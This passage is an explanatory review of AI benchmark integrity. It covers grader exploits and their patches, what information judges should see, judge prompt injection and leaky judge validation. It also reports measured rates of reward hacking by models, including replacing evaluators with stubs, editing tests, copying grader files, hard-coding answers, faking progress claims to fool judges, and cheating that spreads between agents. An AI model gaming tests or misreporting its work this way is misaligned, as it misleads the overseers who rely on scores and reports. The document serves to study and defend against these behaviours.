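The patches stopped almost all the original exploits, but on six benchmarks BenchJack soon found others. In SWE-bench Verified, the patch rejected submissions that contained the dangerous configuration files. The next exploit entered the test process through ordinary project code, which a submission has to be able to change. In SkillsBench, the patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the next exploit used bigger files. In Terminal-Bench, the patch put secret random markers around the test output to stop anyone inserting a forged report. But the agent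 had administrator rights in the container where the tests ran, so it could replace a system program that produced the text between the markers.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the best predictor of whether a patch will last is whether the agent and the source of the grader's data are separate, with different user accounts, processes or containers. If they share an environment, the agent can change the patch too. FrontierSWE, SkillsBench and Terminal-Bench need a redesign for this reason. MLE-bench has a different problem, because its hidden labels come from public Kaggle data and its agents have network access, which they need to reach their models.

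The four benchmarks at the bottom of the table started with better separation. Over three rounds of attack and repair, the share of hackable tasks fell below 10% on all four, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The paper's summary describes a drop from near 100%, which is accurate for three of them, but AgentBench started at 33%. The patch for SWE-bench Pro changed the benchmark's structure by making the workspace read-only, closing the network and moving the parsing of results to the host. After the first round, no exploit worked on its 465 tasks in languages other than Python, but 171 of the 266 Python tasks were still hackable.

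### Terminal Wrench

Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) looked for faults in individual tasks. For their dataset *Terminal Wrench*, they told three leading models to pass the tests for 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks without solving the tasks as intended. After more than 40,000 trials and a second, more thorough round on the promising candidates, they confirmed that 331 tasks (18%) were hackable. The share was 16% for Terminal-Bench 2.0 and 24% for Terminal-Bench Pro, the highest of the five. The same group later counted 323 hackable tasks and reported the share as 16%, but their total counts overlapping tasks twice. Without the duplicates, the share is about 17%.

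BenchJack passed every Terminal-Bench task, but the attackers in Terminal Wrench passed only about one in six. This is largely because BenchJack read the harness's code and found a fault common to all the tasks, while Terminal Wrench's attackers saw only the task and its environment. Those attackers mostly found weak tests. In 2,243 of their 3,632 successful hacks, the submission satisfied the tests but contained no real logic. At most 986 were in categories that involve replacing system tools, tampering with shared data or falsifying measurements. Moving the grader out of the agent's reach would therefore leave many of these tasks hackable.

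Each task needs its own repairs for such faults, and often several. In one task, the agent must configure a virtual display with three screen resolutions. Agents found three independent ways to fake this, so fixing one leaves the other two. Zhong and colleagues automated the repairs with three agents: a hacker that looks for an exploit, a fixer that changes the tests to block it, and a solver that checks whether honest work still passes. On 77 Terminal-Bench tasks, the success rate of a stronger attacking model fell from 39% to 17%. The share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76% to 65%, because some of the new tests rejected correct solutions that the fixer had not foreseen.

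The KernelBench experiment shows why the solver matters. To save time, the team checked each repair against the reference solution alone. The success rate of known exploits fell from 62% to zero, but the final grader also rejected every honest submission. One repair had blocked the standard way of submitting a custom kernel, which the reference solution doesn't use. After the team gave the fixer examples of the rejected honest submissions, honest work passed again at its old rate and the exploits still failed.

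Better tests can't fix every task. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, but from inside the container the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion.

These figures describe older versions. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. Most of the agents it retested then scored higher, so some of the old faults had presumably caused good work to fail. Terminal-Bench has since reached version 4.0.

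### Whether published scores came from such exploits

An exploit written by an auditor shows what a grader would accept, but not that anyone got a published score that way. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show leading models using these exploits in normal runs, and that some might be hard for a model to devise. At least one seems to require more than a tested model could do. In WebArena, the script that stood in for the tested model also answered the requests meant for the judge, which a real model could do only if it were also the judge.

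BenchJack combined several faults to pass all 812 WebArena tasks without doing the work. That perfect score is the upper limit of the inflation, and the actual amount may be far smaller. Zhu and colleagues examined just one of the faults, loose string matching, and estimated that it raised real agents' scores by 5.2%.

Finding out what models did requires reading the transcripts of passing attempts. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) audited 3,810 of them for *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. The violations mostly used a few methods, mainly reading the reference solution in the version history, which leaks the answer but leaves the grader intact. The best-known inflated scores, those of IQuest-Coder and the entries that Terminal-Bench removed, fit this pattern. OpenBlock had also changed the time limits in an early entry, and said it hadn't known this was against the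 rules. Zhong and colleagues treat developer-assisted cheating separately from reward hacking, because fixing the tests can't stop a developer who controls the program that runs the model.

So the objection is largely right about the published scores that anyone has examined. But models sometimes tamper with graders without being told to. Houlamy and colleagues cite a case from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which a model replaced the evaluator with a stub that accepted every submission.

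The objection is also a poor reason to leave a known fault in place. Bercovich writes, "It doesn't matter if the models you're testing play by the book," and thinks a benchmark that can be gamed shouldn't be called a benchmark. That is too strict for a single evaluation with public transcripts, since readers can check how the agent passed, but it is reasonable for a benchmark that people will run on every new model. Later models may find faults that earlier ones missed, as happened with SWE-bench's version history.

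A developer can also repair the benchmark and read the transcripts. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) found that all four agent benchmarks its developers used leaked answers through version history or web search. The developers removed the history, offered the fix to the maintainers, and checked all their runs with a judge model and by hand, finding no significant reward hacking. Since the history was already gone, this doesn't show what their models would have done with it, but it is good evidence that reward hacking didn't inflate the published scores.

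## What should a grader be allowed to see?

A grader that the agent can't tamper with may still reach a wrong verdict because it was given too little or too much information. A judge or human rater reads whatever the evaluator supplies, and details unrelated to the quality of the work can affect the verdict. Besides the task and the submission, an evaluator might show a grader four other items.

| Item | When the grader needs it | How it can bias the verdict |
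|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The task has one correct answer, which the grader may not know | Errors and gaps in the reference become errors in the verdict |
| Identity of the model that did the work | Almost never, though the harness may need it to choose an unrelated judge | The grader favours or penalises a name |
| Other graders' verdicts | To settle a disagreement, after each grader has decided alone | The grader follows the others, so their agreement proves little |
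| The agent's own account of its work | The account is part of the task, such as a report to a customer | The grader accepts a claim of success in place of evidence |

Withholding information from a grader is called blinding. Hiding a model's name removes almost nothing the grader needs, but a grader without the reference answer may be unable to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Grading without the reference

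In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 answers from six models to questions in mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts checked each answer. Five of the models then judged the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with a reference written by a person.

The team measured agreement between judges and analysts with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two graders agree on a share *p* of the cases and would agree on a share *e* by chance, kappa is (*p* − *e*) / (1 − *e*). It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows GPT-4o's results when it had to pick the correct answer from two.

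| Reference | All questions | Questions GPT-4o could answer | Questions it got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o's own answer | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

Using its own answer as the reference seems to help GPT-4o overall, but all the improvement comes from questions it could already answer. On the others, agreement fell from 0.28 to 0.14, though this drop is within the margin of error. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes the mechanism, in which a judge that is confident in its own wrong answer marks down correct ones.

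A good reference can make up for a weaker judge. When grading single answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63 with human-written references, while GPT-4o reached 0.52 with references it wrote itself. In the two-answer task, GPT-4o was still ahead, with 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

These judges are old, and current ones can answer far more questions themselves. But evaluators mostly want to test new models on questions that few models can answer, and the judge may well be no better at those than the model it grades. Kranti and Vajjala also found that judges without a reference tend to give wrong answers too much credit, and that adding a reference reversed up to 85% of a judge's decisions.

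Training makes the problem worse, because the model learns to produce whatever the judge accepts. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school mathematics problems, using verdicts from a judge that had no reference answers. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at 20%. Zhou could measure this only because a separate program compared the answers with an answer key the judge never saw.

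### References that mislead

Giving a grader a wrong reference answer is worse than giving it none. When Krumdick and colleagues deliberately used wrong references, agreement (measured by kappa) was 0.21, compared with 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with the reference answer to an unrelated question. They also checked 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a popular benchmark of conversations, and found that 15 were wrong or inconsistent.

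A correct reference can also mislead a judge if other answers would be equally good. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, tested this by changing only what a judge saw. In one test, the judge looked for errors in news summaries, and the source was the news article. In the other, it checked answers to questions with a single correct answer, and the source was a passage of background knowledge. The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items the judge caught and the share of sound items it accepted, so guessing scores 0.5.

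| What the judge saw | News summaries | Single-answer questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 0.565 | 0.645 |
| Reference only | 0.552 | 0.919 |
| Source only | 0.769 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.618 | 0.903 |

When the judge was given one person's reference summary along with the news article, it wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences, up from 31% with the article alone. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated faithful sentences as unsupported if the summary left out the information in them. For single-answer questions, the reference was the best thing to give the judge, partly because a correct answer repeats it.

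Even for short factual questions, the reference answers can be incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) examined 26 answers that were wrong according to a dataset's references but that annotators judged correct. Judges given only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges given retrieved facts gave them averages of 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, grading by reference wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but an answer that doesn't match should be checked again.

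Some judges ignore the reference answer they are given. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones of the same type, such as another person's name, and told thirteen judges to grade by the reference they had. Half the answers matched it and half did not. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with the correct references to 49.8% with the wrong ones, no better than chance, because it often graded by what it believed. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 49 points to 34, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.

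Lee and colleagues treat this as a failure, but Krumdick and colleagues saw judges overrule a wrong reference and grade the answer correctly. The right behaviour depends on the reference. If it defines what counts as correct, as a company's refund policy does, the judge has to follow it. If it might contain mistakes, the judge should report the conflict to a person, because overruling the reference without reporting it leaves the mistake in place for the next judge.

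The source material is often the most useful thing to show a judge, and it may not need much of it. In another of Kumar and colleagues' tests, a judge that saw only the sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, found 98% as many errors as one that saw everything, with slightly more false alarms. Using a better judge helped far less than providing the source. On a set of 1,100 claims, the best of three judges without the source document scored 0.587 and the worst with it scored 0.775, although their prices differed by a factor of 10 or more.

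### The name of the model

A judge can grade a piece of work without knowing who produced it, and knowing can change the score. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. No model wrote any of the text, which was meant to separate the effect of a label from the effect of writing style. The same models then scored the selections from 1 to 7.

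Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score. This preference disappeared after the team accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges whose scores varied too little, with at least 81% on two neighbouring points of the scale. The team then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or "another language model", and half of the labels were false. The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points, whether or not it was true, and all ten judges scored higher under it.

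A file name can have a similar effect. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) had three recent models score four texts he had written. He changed only the file name, which was either neutral or contained the name of a person or an AI model, and collected 10,944 scores on a 0–10 scale. On average, an AI model's name lowered GPT-6.1 Sol's scores by 0.09 points and Gemini 4 Argon's by 0.20, but raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 0.12.

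The average effects are small, but some single texts showed larger ones. Claude scored one text 0.75 points higher when the file name contained its own name instead of a rival's, and another 0.56 points lower. An evaluator who checks only the average could conclude that a judge is fair when the name raises some scores and lowers others. None of the three judges consistently preferred its own name by much, unlike in Chae and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that a judge that reads "Claude" has to work out that the name refers to itself, whereas "your own" makes that explicit.

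Removing the name doesn't always hide the author. In a second study, Popov looked at the scores that 90 model-written texts received under a neutral file name. After adjustment for each writer's quality and each judge's strictness, Gemini's scores for texts from its own family were 0.55 points too high, GPT's were 0.34 too high, and Claude's were 0.28 too low. Chae and colleagues found no such preference when the items contained no writing by the models, so style is a likely cause.

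Models can also be related through their training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favour "student" models trained on data that the judge, or a model related to it, had generated. The bias is harder to detect on subjective questions, and blinding the judge doesn't reduce it. The evaluator has to choose a judge without this connection, which is difficult when developers don't publish their training data.

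A good reference answer also helps reduce a model judge's bias toward its own answers. In Krumdick and colleagues' experiment, judges wrongly passed their own incorrect answers more often than other models', and human-written references narrowed the gap. Human raters need blinding too. Popov cites a 2022 experiment by Huber and colleagues in which referees rated the same economics paper more highly when a Nobel laureate's name was on it.

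### Verdicts from other graders

If a second grader sees the first one's verdict, the two are no longer independent. Earlier research has tested judges for a bandwagon effect, the tendency to go along with a reported majority. Having every grader decide alone easily avoids this effect. In *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, three judges from different developers score separately, and the benchmark takes the median of their scores. Zheng and colleagues also limit what BenchShield's specialised audit agents read, sending them only the relevant evidence from a run.

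Judges that decide alone can still make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language model judges with cheaper, faster decision models. One decision model made 84 high-confidence errors, and on 82 of them the median of three language models was the same wrong answer. Agreement among a panel of judges is therefore weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests.

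When graders disagree, a person or judge has to read their reasons and make the final decision. The harness can record all the verdicts before showing them to that person or judge.

### The agent's account of its own work

Agents usually explain what they are doing as they work, and evaluators often include these explanations in the transcript a judge reads. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how they affect the judge's verdict, using 800 recordings of agents on websites. The experimenters rewrote the agents' explanations and left every action and screenshot unchanged, so any change in the verdict came from the explanation. The judges were nine models that can read images.

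In one recording, an agent booking a hotel selected 31 March as the check-in date instead of the required 30 March, and the judge failed it. When researchers changed the agent's explanation to claim that it had selected the right date, the judge passed the attempt, although the screenshots still showed the mistake. Inventing progress in this way raised the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o and another judge passed by 20 to 30 percentage points. A more confident tone, with no new claims, raised it by 5 to 10 points.

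Warning the judges not to trust the explanations cut the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. Measures that made judges harder to fool often also made them miss more real successes.

The experimenters wrote the misleading explanations, so these results don't show how often agents mislead judges unprompted. But agents that expect a scorer to read their transcripts may write to suit that reader, and training against such a judge would reward them for it. To decide whether an agent booked the right date, the judge needs the final booking page and perhaps the list of actions. The agent's explanation is more useful for other questions, such as whether it knew it was breaking a rule, which a second reviewer can consider after the first has recorded a verdict.

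### Submissions that address the judge

Judge prompt injection is one of the eight flaws in BenchJack's taxonomy. It arises because a language model receives the grading instructions and the submission as one stream of text, and nothing forces the model to treat the two differently. Wang and colleagues note that automatic code scanners are poor at finding this flaw, so an evaluator has to test for it.

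The defence is to keep the submission separate from the grading instructions. The harness sends the instructions through the channel reserved for the operator and puts the submission in a clearly bounded field, which the instructions tell the judge to assess and never obey. The harness must also escape any text in the submission that imitates the boundary. The judge should have no tools that a submission could lead it to misuse, and it should return its verdict in a fixed format that ordinary code can check.

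These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it, since the judge still has to read the submission. Warnings failed in *Gaming the Judge*, which is a reason not to rely on instructions alone. Giving the judge less text to read is safer. A program can check whether `"abcdef"[::2]` equals `"ace"`, which leaves the judge only questions such as whether the documentation is clear. The judge's input can omit code comments that are irrelevant to that question.

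### Validating a judge on labels it can see

Before using a judge, evaluators usually check it against people. Human raters label a set of submissions as good or bad, the judge grades the same set, and the evaluators compare the results. If the judge's grades closely match the human labels, the evaluators use the judge on new, unlabelled submissions.

This reasoning assumes that the judge reached its verdicts by reading the work. If the human label is somewhere in its input, the judge can copy it, and the evaluation then compares the human labels with themselves. The label could be in a leftover spreadsheet column or part of a file name. The order of the submissions can also reveal it, if the evaluator sends all the good ones before all the bad ones.

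Suppose a team wants a judge to decide whether explanations of the stepped-slices feature are correct. People have accepted 50 explanations and rejected 50, and a script has saved them under names such as "accepted-07". The team runs the judge with these names, then with random names, and finally with "accepted" and "rejected" swapped.

| File names | Good explanations accepted | Bad explanations rejected | Agreement | Kappa |
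|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show the human label | 49 of 50 | 47 of 50 | 96% | 0.92 |
| Random | 40 of 50 | 24 of 50 | 64% | 0.28 |
| Show the opposite label | 4 of 50 | 2 of 50 | 6% | −0.88 |

Half the labels are positive, so chance agreement is 50% and the first kappa is (0.96 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.92. The third row shows that the judge gets this high score mostly by following the file name. New work has no label to follow, so the judge would perform as it does in the second row, where it is barely useful.

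The error carries over into every later score. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring a judge's sensitivity, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity, the share of incorrect answers it rejects. In the example, the true values are 80% and 48%. Suppose a new model writes correct explanations 30% of the time. The judge accepts 80% of those and 52% of the rest, so the reported score is 0.80 × 0.30 + 0.52 × 0.70, or about 60%.

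An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true score = (reported score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the values from the run with random names, the correction gives (0.604 + 0.48 − 1) / 0.28 = 0.30, the right answer. With the values from the leaky run, 0.98 and 0.94, it gives 0.59. The leaky validation made the judge look nearly perfect, so the correction barely changes the original 0.604.

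To prevent this, the evaluator can use the same code to build the judge's input during validation and real use, and give that code no access to the labels. Random file names and a shuffled order remove the less obvious clues. The evaluator can also swap the visible labels, as in the third row, to quickly test whether any remaining clues affect the verdict.

A milder form of circularity arises when the human raters and the judge use the same reference. Krumdick and colleagues gave the same human-written reference answers to their analysts and to the judges. This is a fair test of whether a judge applies a reference as a person would. But if a reference is wrong, the analysts and the judge may make the same mistake, which then counts as agreement. The analysts could consult other sources, and the team had checked its references carefully, so the effect is probably small here. It might have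 been larger with MT-Bench's original references. The team also removed the 13% of questions or answers on which the analysts reached no clear verdict, so its figures describe the easier cases.

High agreement can also come from a judge that is right for the wrong reasons. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) therefore scores the reason a judge gives for flagging a document as well as the flag itself. When Kumar and colleagues gave a judge the wrong source document, it found 76% of the real errors, compared with 61% when it had no source, but only because it flagged more overall. Its false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. *GPBam* has its judges grade three control submissions for each case: the reference solution, the solution to another case, and an answer that only repeats the facts. A judge that gives a good mark to either of the last two isn't assessing the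 legal argument.

### Feedback and simulated users

Information can also leak from the grader to the agent. A judge's comments on a first attempt, or the log of a failed test, can reveal the expected answer before the second attempt. Even the name of a failed test can reveal too much if it includes an input that is missing from the task description. Zheng and colleagues therefore count released feedback and logs among the parts of the evaluation that need protection. Repeated numerical scores can also leak answers, even without comments.

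Hiding the requirements from the judge would prevent such leaks, but its feedback might then make the answers worse. Kumar and colleagues had two models revise their own answers to tasks with precise formatting and content requirements, and used a program to count how many requirements each version met. The original answers met 84% of the requirements. That share fell to 70% after feedback from a judge that had seen neither the task nor its requirements. It rose to 87% when the models were told to revise without any feedback, and to 90% when they were given an accurate list of the failed requirements.

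The list worked best, and it contained only requirements that the models had already received in the task. An evaluator can do the same by letting the judge see the reference but limiting its feedback to fixed messages that each name a requirement from the task description. If a task needs more detailed comments, the final score should come from new questions that the comments didn't cover.

Simulated users can leak information in the same way. Many tests of customer-service agents use a second language model to play the customer, with a brief that describes who the customer is and what they want. Part of the agent's job is to find this out by asking. If the simulated customer recites the whole brief in its first message, the agent doesn't have to ask, and the test becomes easier than its designers intended.

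A brief that contains the expected outcome can cause a worse leak. Suppose the customer wants to change a non-refundable ticket and the agent should refuse. A simulated customer whose brief mentions the refusal might accept it at once, or tell the agent that the change isn't allowed. The designer can avoid this by limiting the brief to what a real customer would know and keeping the expected outcome in the grader. Details the agent should ask for can stay in the harness, which gives each one to the simulated customer when the agent asks for it.

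## How often do models use these leaks, and how is it found out?

Studies of how often models cheat without exploits built by an auditor such as BenchJack report rates from zero to more than 90%. Much of that variation comes from the tests, because a model that almost never cheats on one test can cheat more than half the time on another.

### METR's findings in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, from June 2025, is mainly about OpenAI's o3. On RE-Bench, a small set of machine learning research tasks, o3 reward-hacked in 39 of 128 runs, or about 30%. On HCAST, a larger collection of mostly software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs, or 0.7%. METR thought the rates might differ because agents can see the code that scores them on RE-Bench, but rarely on HCAST.

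The agent cheated in almost every run of one RE-Bench task. The task is to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, while keeping the resulting weights close to those of a reference model. The agent had access to the reference weights, so it could copy them and skip the training. In other runs, o3 altered the timing function. METR tried several changes to the instructions, but they did little to stop the cheating.

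o3 didn't seem confused about what users wanted. When METR asked whether its approach matched the user's intentions, it answered no ten times out of ten.

### CAISI's review of its own logs

CAISI searched for cheating in logs it had collected for other purposes, so the models and the number of attempts per task vary. It had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it built the tool described in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. Three language models read each transcript, together with its score, the intended solution and a rubric. The rubric lists the kinds of cheating known for that benchmark, gives examples of what does and doesn't count, and has a category for any other cheating. Each reviewer reports what it found, where, and its confidence from 1 to 10. CAISI counted a detection if the average confidence was at least 5.

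CAISI staff began with reviewers that flagged too much, such as every internet search. They then read the flagged transcripts and narrowed the criteria. The reviewers had trouble telling whether an attempt had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the score. The reviewers also mistook ordinary flag-hunting for cheating until they could see the intended solution. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported.

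| Benchmark | What the agent did | Successful cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 tasks | Found a flag or walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Read a newer version of the code | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 tasks | Satisfied the tests without a real fix | o4-mini: 5 |
| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Produced the required effect without the intended vulnerability | Opus 4, o3, o4-mini, o1 and GPT-4o, often on the same tasks |

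Each model attempted the SWE-bench tasks once, so o4-mini's five cases are 1% of its attempts. In one, the bug was a check that failed when it shouldn't, and o4-mini simply disabled it. Opus 4 looked at later commits in some projects' histories, but CAISI found no run in which it saw the fix for the bug it was working on.

Unsuccessful attempts were far more common. All 14 models in one Cybench comparison tried to guess a flag on at least one task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but none guessed correctly. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini edited test files eight times, and four other models did so on one or two tasks each. The edits didn't affect their scores because the harness restores those files before grading. On CVE-Bench, several models weakened their own copy of the target's source code, presumably in an attempt to affect the real server.

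Whether guessing a flag is cheating is debatable, since a wrong guess harms nobody and a human contestant might try one. The instructions didn't settle such questions. CAISI acknowledges that it never told agents not to look up Cybench flags, so the three solutions GPT-5 found online broke no stated rule. The CVE-Bench rules were too strict because they banned looking up "any additional information", even though CAISI considered it reasonable to download the target's source code. Correcting the rules also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

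### Tests that honest work cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids having to decide what counts as cheating. It uses a model to alter the tests of existing benchmarks so that the tests contradict the written task. In the ABS example, a test might be changed to require that `"abcdef"[::2]` return `"acf"`. One version of each task makes a single test wrong, and the other keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. The agent is told to follow the written task, and to report any flawed test and stop, so an agent that passes has ignored its instructions.

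GPT-5 passed 76% of 349 SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test, and 54% of those with contradictory tests. On 103 short LiveCodeBench problems with one wrong test, it passed three (2.9%). The agents had a full set of tools on SWE-bench but none on LiveCodeBench, so the difference isn't only due to the tasks.

The wording of the prompt had a large effect on how often models cheated on LiveCodeBench. When told to pass all of a set of contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated on 92% of problems. The strict instructions cut this to 1%, and cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The prompt mattered less on SWE-bench, where looser wording raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%.

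Letting agents give up officially, by ending a run and asking for a human, helped more there. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents also solved fewer of the original tasks.

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems. Each came in a folder with most of the tests and the script that runs them, and the agents could edit everything in it. On the 145 problems with sound tests, where an honest solution could pass, clear reward hacking was rare: one case for OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, three for Claude Code with Sonnet 4, and one for Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The other nine were in effect accidental versions of ImpossibleBench's tasks, because their tests rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules.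 Codex hard-coded answers on four of these, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on two.

GPT-5 took part in all of these tests.

| Test | What counted as cheating | GPT-5's result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, CAISI's logs | Passing with newer code or by fitting the tests | 0 of 498 tasks |
| EvilGenie, sound problems | Hard-coding answers or editing tests | 1 of 145 |
| ImpossibleBench, short problems, one wrong test | Passing | 3 of 103 |
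| Cybench, CAISI's logs | Solving the task with an online solution | 3 cases on 40 tasks |
| EvilGenie, flawed problems | Hard-coding answers or editing tests | 4 of 9 |
| ImpossibleBench, SWE-bench, contradictory tests | Passing | 54% of 349 |
| ImpossibleBench, SWE-bench, one wrong test | Passing | 76% of 349 |

The 76% is how often GPT-5 cheats when cheating is the only way to pass, not the share of its ordinary scores that comes from cheating. If 2% of a benchmark's tasks had a wrong test and the agent cheated on 76% of those, its score would rise by about 1.5 percentage points.

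How a model behaves on impossible tasks is also weak evidence of what it does on hard but solvable ones. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* raises this objection to ImpossibleBench, and reports that models exploit the evaluation software on realistic tasks from GSO, a benchmark in which agents make code run faster.

### When an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures what models do when they can solve a task honestly but a shortcut is available. The tasks involve cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up code and reconstructing missing records. As in many public benchmarks, the agent's workspace also contains material meant for the grader. In one run, o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a 50 MB log, which takes about eight steps if done honestly. Instead, it listed the folder, found a grader file containing the identifiers and copied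 them, all in two steps.

Each of 13 models attempted 40 task instances and 35 chains of linked tasks. The table shows the share of runs in which the model used an exploit, both on the standard tasks and on harder versions that offer the same shortcuts but take more work to solve honestly.

| Model | Standard | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
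| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.8% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o1 | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| o3-mini | 7.1% | 13.8% |
| o4-mini | 8.4% | 15.2% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

All 13 rates rose on the harder tasks, although the increases from zero are too small to be individually significant. In ImpossibleBench, models cheated more on tasks whose original versions were easy. Its tasks cannot be passed honestly, so difficulty mainly makes it harder to understand the code well enough to cheat. In Thaman's tasks, difficulty makes the honest route less attractive while the shortcut stays as easy as before.

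The two DeepSeek models share an architecture and initial training on text. After that, V3 learned mainly from examples, while R1-Zero learned by reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's rate is 13.9%, compared with 0.6% for V3. Thaman calls this an association because the models differ in all of their later training, not just one step.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) also found that reinforcement learning for reasoning increased reward hacking (also called specification gaming). The rate rose in all four pairs of open models, by between 32% and 170%. The increase from DeepSeek's V3 to R1 was 56%, far less than the 23-fold difference between V3 and R1-Zero in Thaman's tasks. R1 and R1-Zero are different models, and the two studies used different tasks, so the size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

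Five of the eight environments involve no programming. In one, the model handles customer service and has to send each customer a link for rating the conversation. The measure is how much more often it omits the link for an angry customer than for a friendly one. In a data entry task, which does involve programming, one of the files to summarise is empty, and the model cheats if it invents a summary. Grok 4 had the highest average cheating rate across the eight environments, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 had the lowest. In EvilGenie, though, Sonnet 3.7 had an unusually high rate on the sound problems, so a ranking of models by honesty on one set of tasks may not hold on another.

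Thaman also tested a hardened environment, with less access to files, protected scoring paths, stricter checks of each step and randomised intermediate results. The exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative reduction of 87.7%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The 6.5% starting rate is higher than the 4.6% average of the standard rates above, presumably because this comparison covers a different mix of runs. The most effective single measure, which combined strict formats and protected scoring paths, reduced exploits by 41.5%.

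### What newer models do

Newer models still cheat, some more than their predecessors. METR (2026) detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR adds that the prompt and the wording of the task can affect cheating rates.

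Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examined cybersecurity tests in which the agent has to find a flag using only the permitted targets. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that more capable models didn't do so more often. Common methods were searching the web for solutions, attacking systems outside the test, and probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives GPT-5.4's rate as 14.1%, which would be 67 of the 475 runs per model reported in Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026). The rate counts attempts, and AISI, which reads transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, knows of no successful cheat in the scores it has reported.

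Anthropic's models have improved on some measures. According to *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. An instruction not to cheat lowered the rates to 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, the same kind of instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6's rate was 31.6% with the instruction and 24.0% without it.

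### Cheating that spreads between agents

All these rates come from agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which agents could see one another's work. Each programming problem had a faulty test that only a cheat could pass, and the instructions prohibited cheating. In the first experiment, 7% of agents working alone cheated, compared with 94% of agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in a shared record.

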